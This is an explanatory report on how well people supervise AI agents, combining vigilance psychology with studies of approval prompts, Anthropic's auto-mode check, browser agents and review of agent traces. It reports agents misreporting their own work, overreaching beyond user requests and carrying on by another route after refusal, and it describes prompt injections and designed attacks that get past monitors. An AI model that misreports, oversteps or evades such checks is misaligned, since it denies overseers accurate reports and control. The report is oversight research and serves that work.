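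The same figures partly support Willison. The attempts came from OpenAI's own testing sessions. After one session turned up new attacks, the company had to update the monitor, which raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day. Before the update, the monitor would have missed about a fifth of the attacks. Willison welcomed the rapid response and the logged-out mode, but he argued that 99% is a failing grade in security because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. In December 2025, OpenAI itself wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported.

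So Willison was wrong if he meant that OpenAI had built few other defenses, but he had a point about new attacks. Those are the most likely to get past the trained model and the monitor, leaving only the user to stop them. The user will struggle to spot such an attack because the instructions may be invisible on the page. She would then see only the agent opening an old email, which could easily be part of the job. Willison called it an unfair burden to leave such security decisions to users.

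OpenAI has since stopped requiring users of its cloud browser to watch, which makes the agent less work to use but removes a protection. Watch mode paused the agent regardless of what the model did. Confirmation requests depended on the model, because OpenAI trained its earlier agents to ask for them, and an injection that took control of the model might have stopped it from asking. If confirmations still depend on the model in ChatGPT Work, a successful attack could run from start to finish without the user seeing a request.

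## How well do people keep watch over something that rarely fails?

Watch mode could keep a user at her screen, but it could not make her notice a wrong address. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on military teams. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

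### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a plain white dial, one step per second. It occasionally skipped a step, and the person watching had to report each skip. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, at most about one movement in a hundred was a skip, which matches the error rate in our supplier accounts.

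In Mackworth's 1948 results, people caught about 85% of the skips in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and about 75% in the second half hour. Detection fell only slightly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many other signals, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If the owner of our firm follows the same pattern, she will watch most of the agent's two-hour run at the lower detection rate.

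Still, 75% is hardly a collapse. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found only a small loss when the signal, such as a spot of light, did not move. Moving signals like Mackworth's produced a larger loss, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. He also complained that researchers had rarely measured how well people could spot the signal before the watch began, so the exact size of the decline was unknown. Averages also hide differences between people. Belton (1958), in *Individual Differences in Performance on an Auditory Vigilance Task*, had students listen for certain sequences in 48 minutes of spoken digits. Among the introverts, almost as many improved as declined.

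Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decrement. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) history of the field, telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev's account is more complicated. In one condition, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Having to wait made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came. In another condition, Mackworth told people to be on high alert and expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference. The call is weak evidence that encouragement helps. Klein and Feltmate count it as an interruption,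 and it may have helped mainly by breaking up a dull two hours.

### How many errors should a good watcher miss?

Even a fully alert watcher will miss errors, because some errors look normal and some correct actions look wrong. A correct payment to an unfamiliar account may look more suspicious than a wrong payment to a familiar one. The owner therefore has to decide how suspicious an action must look before she stops the agent. If she stops it on slight suspicion, she catches more errors but also interrupts more correct work.

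Signal detection theory describes this trade-off with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the average difference in suspiciousness between errors and sound actions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which she objects, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The higher it is, the more reluctant she is to object. In the simplest version of the theory, suspiciousness follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of action, which gives:

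- hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The hit rate is the share of errors she objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions she objects to.

Suppose that d′ is 2, so that she can tell errors from sound actions fairly well. The run contains 3 errors and 297 sound actions. On average, her results would be:

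| Criterion | Errors caught | False alarms | Misses and false alarms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 47 | 47.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 8.3 |
| 2.3 | 10% | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| She never objects | 0% | 0 | 3 |

With a criterion of 0, she catches most errors but also stops the agent unnecessarily about once every two and a half minutes.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she should object only when an action is more likely to be an error than not. Before she looks, the odds are 99 to 1 that the action is sound. Suspicion at level c multiplies the odds of an error by e^(d′c). With d′ = 2, the odds are even when e^(2c) = 99, so the ideal criterion is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. At that level she catches about 10% of the errors and makes an average of 2.9 mistakes in total, barely better than the 3 she would make if she never objected.

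So a watcher who misses nine errors in ten may be alert and sensible, because rarity alone is enough to explain the misses. But misses and false alarms are seldom equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal criterion falls to ln(99/k)/2. When a miss is about 13 times as bad, the criterion is 1 and she should catch half the errors. A wrong payment could easily be several hundred times as bad as a short pause. If every error were like that, she ought to stop the agent even more than 47 times, and few people would put up with so many interruptions.

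Better sensitivity helps much more. With d′ at 4, and misses and false alarms equally bad, the ideal watcher catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm about once in four runs.

People adjust their criterion in the direction the theory recommends. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, who showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. In some rows, one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied the share of such rows between 2% and 36%. When the larger discs were more common, people caught a greater proportion of them and raised more false alarms.

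### Seeing worse, objecting less or looking away

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what changes during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people raise their criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to spot brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand, and found that sensitivity fell, meaning people became less able to tell the pauses from normal movement. Jerison and Pickett suggested that people sometimes stop attending to the display, by looking away or daydreaming.

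In principle, false alarms can separate these explanations. Lower sensitivity reduces hits and increases false alarms, while a higher criterion reduces both. A person who isn't paying attention produces neither hits nor false alarms, which can look like a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

In practice, most watchers raise too few false alarms for the test to work. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a false-alarm rate near zero cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity. The ideal watcher in our example raises about one false alarm in seven runs, and nobody would notice if she became stricter. Skinner and Giesbrecht propose using a task in which most pictures stay on screen for 800 milliseconds and a tenth of them for 1,120. People get worse at spotting the longer ones within about three minutes,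 so researchers could repeat the test many times and encourage participants to guess more freely. At the time, nobody had reported using the task this way.

The evidence for a loss of sensitivity looked strong in 1995, when See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a decline in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later challenged such results with an experiment in which people picked out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. The stream included some lures, which were the names of other creatures. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every response. But people mistook lures for targets often enough for false alarms to be measurable, and when the researchers compared only targets with lures, the criterion still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

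Newer studies measure how detection changes with the strength of the signal, which lets researchers estimate lapses of attention separately. The first such study found changes in sensitivity, criterion and lapses, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later ones found only the criterion and lapses to contribute robustly. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) also cites a new study by McCarley and colleagues that found no change in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out sensitivity losses in every kind of watch, and some older results support them. In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman found a loss when sounds came 30 times a minute and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. An agent that acts every 24 seconds is much slower, so its supervisor is more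 likely to become reluctant to object, or to stop attending for a while, than to lose sensitivity.

Researchers also disagree about why attention drifts. Some think a long watch uses up a limited mental resource. Others think people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, and gradually give a dull task less attention. Lupiáñez and colleagues favour a mixture of causes, but they cite two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. That is hard to explain if people had run out of attention. It suggests that a business owner watching her own money may stay more attentive than a student watching a clock, though the radar operators had strong motives too.

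### When the machine does most of the work

A machine that usually works gives its supervisor another reason to look away. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that could not be automated. One such task is watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour.

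The other remaining task is taking over when something goes wrong. People who have only been watching are badly prepared for this because they are out of practice and lack the detailed picture of the current state that they would have built up by running the process by hand. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Human-factors researchers call a person without this picture "out of the loop". If our owner stops the agent at action 180, she has to find out which suppliers it has already paid before she can safely continue by hand. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

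In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people monitor an automated system. Over four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulator, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed. For some participants, the system handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant system caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for people with the changing system. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught the system's failures efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant.

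These researchers were studying automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. A low catch rate alone doesn't prove complacency, because even an ideal watcher may miss most errors when they are rare enough, as the supplier example shows. But even the better system in this experiment missed one malfunction in eight, so its failures were much more common than errors in the supplier accounts. People with the changing system also managed to catch most of the failures while flying.

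The second experiment makes the first more relevant to agents, because few people delegate work in order to watch it being done. While the agent does the accounts, the owner will probably answer her email, so she will have a second task, as the participants who were also steering did. Developers also try to make agents perform consistently, and people checked the consistent system poorly.

### Drivers with little to do

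Partially automated cars provide a test closer to everyday life. The car steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, while the driver must watch the road and step in when the car can't handle a situation. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews 20 papers on how well drivers do this. It cites one analysis of a more advanced system whose drivers needed to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles.

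People often report a lower workload, less engagement and more mind wandering after driving with automation than after driving manually. In these studies, declining vigilance usually shows up as slower responses to hazards, both compared with manual driving and as the drive goes on. McWilliams and Ward attribute the decline to underload, meaning that drivers disengage because the task requires so little of them.

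Only 2 of the 20 papers used real roads, and no drive lasted more than an hour. Of the 14 papers that staged hazards, 9 gave each driver only one. This keeps failures realistically rare, but it gives only one observation of each person per drive, so a slow reaction may be bad luck. McWilliams and Ward also excluded studies that let drivers do other tasks, although people are more likely to use a phone when the car is partly driving itself. The findings therefore describe drivers who are trying to follow the rules, and ordinary drivers may well do worse.

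Unlike a driver watching the road, who can usually recognise a stopped car as a problem, the owner of our firm could look straight at a wrong email address and see nothing unusual.

### From clock hands to agents

Each skip of Mackworth's pointer was brief, but anyone who saw it recognized it. Agents' errors differ in ways that make a watcher's job easier in some respects and harder in others.

Many errors stay visible, which makes them easier to catch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more reliably the longer the signals last, up to about four seconds. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline at all for signals that remain in view. A wrong category stays in the spreadsheet, so an owner whose mind wanders for five minutes can still find it. A wrong address is on screen only until the agent clicks send,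 so catching it is more like detecting a brief signal in a vigilance test.

The slow pace may also help, because people keep watch better when events come slowly, and the agent takes only two and a half actions a minute. This advantage could disappear with a faster agent. One that did the same work in ten minutes would take 30 actions a minute, the rate at which Parasuraman's listeners lost sensitivity.

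The agent's errors are much harder to recognise than the signals in laboratory studies. Participants in those studies know what the signal looks like, but the owner doesn't know whether the next problem will be a wrong address, amount or category. She may also need information that isn't on the screen, such as which supplier asked for the price list, so her ability to tell errors from correct work is probably poor from the start.

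It is less clear that complex work makes people's performance decline faster. Jack Adams and colleagues (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, describe watches of two and a half to three hours over complex displays of letters and numbers. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in experiments by Adams's group with between 6 and 36 signal sources, performance declined little or not at all, but was far from perfect throughout. Jerison, however, found that people watching three displays at once got worse almost immediately. If supervising an agent resembles Adams's task, the owner may do about as badly in the first ten minutes as in the last, and shorter watches would not solve the problem.

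An agent's errors are also rarer than the signals in most experiments. Some classic studies of the decrement used about 30 signals an hour. Our agent makes three errors in two hours, and many agents make fewer. A watcher who sees hours of good work learns to expect more of it, so her criterion should rise.

None of this replaces experiments with agents themselves. In at least one such experiment, people caught fewer bad commands as a coding session went on.

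### What helps a watcher

Good evidence supports taking breaks, even short ones. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. But a break from watching an agent only helps if the agent stops too, because otherwise it may do something like send an email while no one is watching.

Feedback also works in experiments but is harder to arrange, because the owner may not learn that she missed an error until a supplier complains. Someone could plant known errors in the agent's work, or have her practise on old runs whose errors are already known. Several studies give some support to this kind of practice. People who trained with frequent signals did better on a later test than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals in the test were rare.

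Changing what the watcher sees may help more than trying to keep her alert. People detect stronger signals more often, and their performance declines less over time. Parasuraman also found that listeners kept their sensitivity, even when sounds came quickly, if they did not have to compare each sound with one in memory. By the same reasoning, an agent's interface could show the address on an email next to the address on file and highlight any difference. This suggestion extrapolates from experiments with tones and flashes to office work.

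Watching fewer actions should also help. Suppose 30 of the agent's 300 actions are emails and payments, and these include two of the three errors. If the owner watches only those 30, the odds against an error are 14 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. With the same sensitivity, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal criterion falls to 1.3 and she catches 37% of the errors among the emails and payments instead of 10%. She would have to find the third error, the wrong category, afterwards, when she can still correct it. If the agent's work were easy to resume, her criterion would fall further because each false alarm would be less disruptive.

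The owner could also do some of the work herself. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people caught more of an automated system's failures after they had taken the task back for ten minutes. Entering a few invoices by hand would also give her practice and a better idea of where the accounts stand, though it would take up some of the time she hoped to save.

The evidence for simply telling people to be careful is much weaker. Anthropic's advice to keep a close watch on Claude in Chrome resembles Mackworth's warning about the danger zone, which did not help his participants catch more signals.

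## Do people catch an agent's errors when they supervise it live?

In an experiment by Anthropic, people caught fewer bad commands as a coding session went on. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study, where Claude Code asked them to approve its actions. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the rest approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

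Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but the low starting rate is more worrying, since even fresh testers missed the command about five times in six.

The rarity of dangerous commands doesn't explain much of this, because anyone who can easily tell them from safe ones should catch most of them, even if only one command in a hundred is dangerous. Most testers probably didn't read the request or didn't understand it. The decline over the session is harder to interpret, because each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late results come from different people. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless requests, which would help to show whether those who saw the planted command later had stopped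 reading or had become more reluctant to object.

The testers had no project of their own at stake, and a developer has more reason to read a command that would delete her own database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing the case for its own automated check, which it built to block irreversible and destructive actions, so clearly dangerous commands suited the check well.

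13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that working developers catch. The result is still good evidence that people can approve requests without really considering them, and that a long series of requests makes this worse.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accepted 93% of requests at that time, compared with 97% later.

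Those approval rates don't prove fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were bad. They don't prove trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and warns against treating them as evidence that the user wants the same answer next time. Refusing can also be unsatisfying. One practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

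Some requests don't give even an alert reader enough information to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the person who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. Our firm's owner has the same difficulty if she sees only "send prices.pdf" and an address.

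Many users write rules to avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

### Auto mode

Anthropic calls its automated check auto mode. On 22 October 2026, two months after making auto mode the default in Claude Code, the company announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps a week later, on most individual and team plans. Anthropic also said that administrators of enterprise accounts would get an email before their default changed.

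In Anthropic's earlier description, auto mode first lets through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A fast filter then examines the rest and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a language model reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and removes what the agent has read because an attacker could hide instructions there.

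Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode let through, so having them also review everything it allowed would have raised the total blocked to 943.

The check did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, and auto mode's check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It raised false alarms on only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

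Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also found weaknesses. It designed attacks to get past the check, and Anthropic reduced the share that succeeded from 12% to 7%. In another company's test, none of 720 prompt injections worked against three Claude models in auto mode. However, fewer than one in a thousand worked against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so there were few successful attacks for it to prevent.

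Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

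Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode's check would probably also have missed the misdirected price list. The owner did tell the agent to send price lists, and the check, as Anthropic first described it, can't read the email that shows which supplier wanted one.

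### Fewer requests, in plain language

If people approve carelessly because they get too many requests, software could filter out the harmless ones so that people see only the few that matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, which went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, and to post publicly that the user was travelling. Every request described the action in plain language, including the recipient, amount or data involved.

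One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had screened the actions beforehand, letting eight through and referring ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked | Total time |
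|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which refers doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 46% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model referred every case of overreach to a person and removed most of the harmless requests. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than people who had to answer all 18 requests. Approval fatigue can't explain much of this, because ten requests in a few minutes are unlikely to exhaust anyone.

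Some of the approvals may have been sensible. In each of the first two groups, more than 80% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't asked for but a real traveller might welcome. Far fewer approved the public post. But in the group with rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

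Participants also chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. In this group, 148 cases of overreach went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's explicit approval. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although none of the tasks required such information and "never" would not have interfered with them. People in all three groups felt that they had a lot of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether supervision works.

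The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan also added people to the rules group later without randomly assigning them, although the result was similar among the original participants. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still differed significantly from those who answered every request, but not from the group with the model.

Yan's participants refused 60% of the overreaching actions when they had to approve every action, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The plain descriptions, the short session and the higher share of bad actions may all have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say which mattered most.

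### Watching a browser agent

In both of those experiments, the agent waited for the person's answer. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead had people watch an agent that continued unless they objected. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into a choice they might not otherwise make. On one site, the box for agreeing to data sharing was already ticked. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched OpenAI's Operator do the other eight. The participants saw recordings, so they couldn't redirect the agent. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

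According to Tang and colleagues' table of results, participants were less likely to fall for dark patterns when supervising in ten of the 16 tasks, equally likely in four and more likely in two, although the paper's text gives the first figure as 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's decision could change a result by nine percentage points.

Even the ten improvements don't measure how much supervision helped, because they are relative to people working alone. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator alone had avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs succeeded at least 91% of the time on those 11, and 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25% of the time on the five that needed a person's judgement. People working alone did worse on four of those five, so supervision may have helped there, but the supervisors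 still missed a lot.

Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. The researchers counted this as success, and it may well be the right response. But stopping had no consequences for participants, whereas the owner of our firm would still need her accounts done.

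Supervision also narrowed people's attention, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. One participant hadn't seen the other products in a shop because the agent had already clicked on one. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices.

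### Preventing errors and catching them

A team that included several of the same researchers next tested supervision on the live web in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study had 48 participants and compared four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not comparably improve people's ability to intervene once such an action was visible.

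The number of errors that get through depends on how many the agent makes and what share its supervisor catches. Suppose an agent makes four errors in a job and its supervisor catches one in four, so three get through. If planning halves the number of errors and she still catches one in four, one and a half get through on average.

Planning lets people rule out mistakes they can foresee. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed planned with their agents for this reason. The owner might add to the plan that the agent may send price lists only by replying to the suppliers who asked for them. This would prevent the misdirected email without her having to notice it.

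Whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they could tell, during the run, that their judgement was needed, so having a stop button wasn't enough. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The study had 48 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in catching errors.

### Taking part in the work

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that gives people a larger part in the work. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and shows the formula, the cells involved and an explanation. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative without losing the original. Pista also lists its planned actions and assumptions before it starts, but the researchers didn't want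 to rely on the plan alone, citing work by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used Pista for one finance task and an ordinary version of the same agent for another. The ordinary version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. An average of 2.12 issues were identified per session with Pista, compared with 1.75 without it. The researchers report no significance test for this difference, and the count includes issues that the software pointed out. The spreadsheets were hardly better with Pista, meeting 53% of the requirements compared with 50% without it.

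Participants' understanding improved more clearly. Their explanations of what the agent had done and why contained 4.38 relevant points on average with Pista and 2.94 without. With Pista, their corrections were also less than half as long, because they could refer to one step instead of describing the whole task again. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants found errors that a review afterwards would have missed. Their evidence is mainly what participants said. One mentioned a formatting decision that they would never have thought to check, and five said Pista's list of assumptions revealed discrepancies. But no participant received step-by-step formulas and explanations to review at the end. The study therefore shows that taking part can reveal more than a finished spreadsheet and a summary do, but not how it compares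 with a careful review of the trace.

One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check its work thoroughly. Each task took about 15 minutes, and over a longer job, clicking through to the next step could become as automatic as approving a command.

### Having an answer before the agent does

People who participate, watch or approve requests may see the same screen, but they compare the agent's action with different things. Four of Pista's users said its steps matched how they would have done the task themselves, and two of those four found that this made departures from their own approach easier to notice. The people who watched Operator mostly followed the path it had chosen and reacted when something surprised them. That can catch an odd action but not a plausible mistake, such as an email to the wrong supplier. People who approve requests out of habit don't compare the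 action with anything.

The evidence is strongest on routine approval, which protected people poorly in both a large test with commands and a small one with plain descriptions. Participation clearly helped people understand the work, but there is still little evidence that it helps them catch more errors.

The owner could take part in a few of the 300 actions, though not all of them. For example, before showing her the address the agent chose for the price list, the software could ask her which supplier should receive it. She couldn't answer by clicking "approve", and any mismatch with the agent's choice would be obvious before the email went out. None of these experiments tested such a question.

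## What can a reviewer find once the work is done?

A reviewer can take her time, but she can only find errors that left a trace, and only if she looks in the right place.

The owner of our firm can inspect the output, the changes the agent made, the trace and the results of any tests. Each can look fine when something is wrong:

| What she inspects | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
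| Output | The finished spreadsheet | A wrong category that looks plausible; anything the agent did elsewhere |
| Changes | Each cell the agent altered, with the old and new values | Emails and payments; invoices the agent never opened |
| Trace | The agent's actions, the results and its own account of them | One bad action among 300; a step the agent reported wrongly |
| Test results | Whether the work passes particular checks | Any error the checks don't cover |

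If she tests whether the entries add up to the amount that left the bank, the test will miss both errors. The invoice in the wrong category doesn't change the total, and the payment to the wrong account was for the right amount.

Software tests have similar gaps. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 code changes by AI agents that had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them. Some of the stricter tests check for details that nobody had asked for, so the true share of faulty changes is probably lower, but passing the first tests clearly didn't show that a change was correct.

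### Errors outside the output

The owner could check every cell of the spreadsheet, find them all correct and still not know that the agent sent one supplier's price list to another. Checking the finished work also won't show that an agent opened a confidential file it didn't need, because reading a file doesn't change it. To find such errors, she has to check a record of the agent's actions or the place where they took effect, such as the folder of sent emails.

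Serious damage may be especially likely to occur outside the work being reviewed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse. Five of these affected systems outside the project, and only one was confined to the code or the immediate task. About three-quarters of the 1,361 cases of easily reversed damage were in the code or the task. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and the researchers could only find problems that developers had complained about in the chat, so they would have missed damage that nobody noticed, such as a misdirected email.

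Work that the agent skipped is hard to see too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology company, 12 per study, checked the work of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent. In the first study, participants asked the agent to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts gave a wrong result, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled through the appetizer section. Even if every recipe on such a list is correct, the list doesn't show which ones are missing. A participant in a later study could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

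### How far to trust a trace

An agent's own statements in a trace are weaker evidence than the commands and results the software recorded. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that agents misreported their own work in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something. For example, agents said that tests or uploads had succeeded when they had not. The study counted only episodes that led to a complaint, so the figure isn't the share of all reports that are false. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes, even as problems became less frequent overall. A reviewer should therefore check important claims against a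 record the agent didn't write. For the supplier accounts, she could use the bank statement and the sent emails.

Even an accurate trace can be too long to review comfortably. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of summary in their second study: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When participants judged whether finished answers were correct, they recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

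People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent may have made a mistake in one of the steps. For example, "Find the supplier's address, attach the price list, send it" is a reasonable process even if the agent found the wrong address. The developers who treated a good plan as a record of the finished work took the same risk.

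For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
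| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the difference came from two correct answers rejected by people using the ordinary trace. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is slightly better supported but still uncertain.

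The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. It showed a green tick when the trace recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent had not met it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks reassured people. A clear summary makes a trace quicker to read, but it can also repeat the agent's mistake and make it more convincing.

### From a check to a repair

Reviewers of code can run it as well as read about it, but they still have to know what to try. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who had at least basic skills in the programming language Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced three kinds of output:

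- correct code;
- code with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks;
- code with a blatant defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment that explained the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew the checks covered only basic functions. They easily noticed the blatant defects, but resolved only 28 of 71 silent ones.

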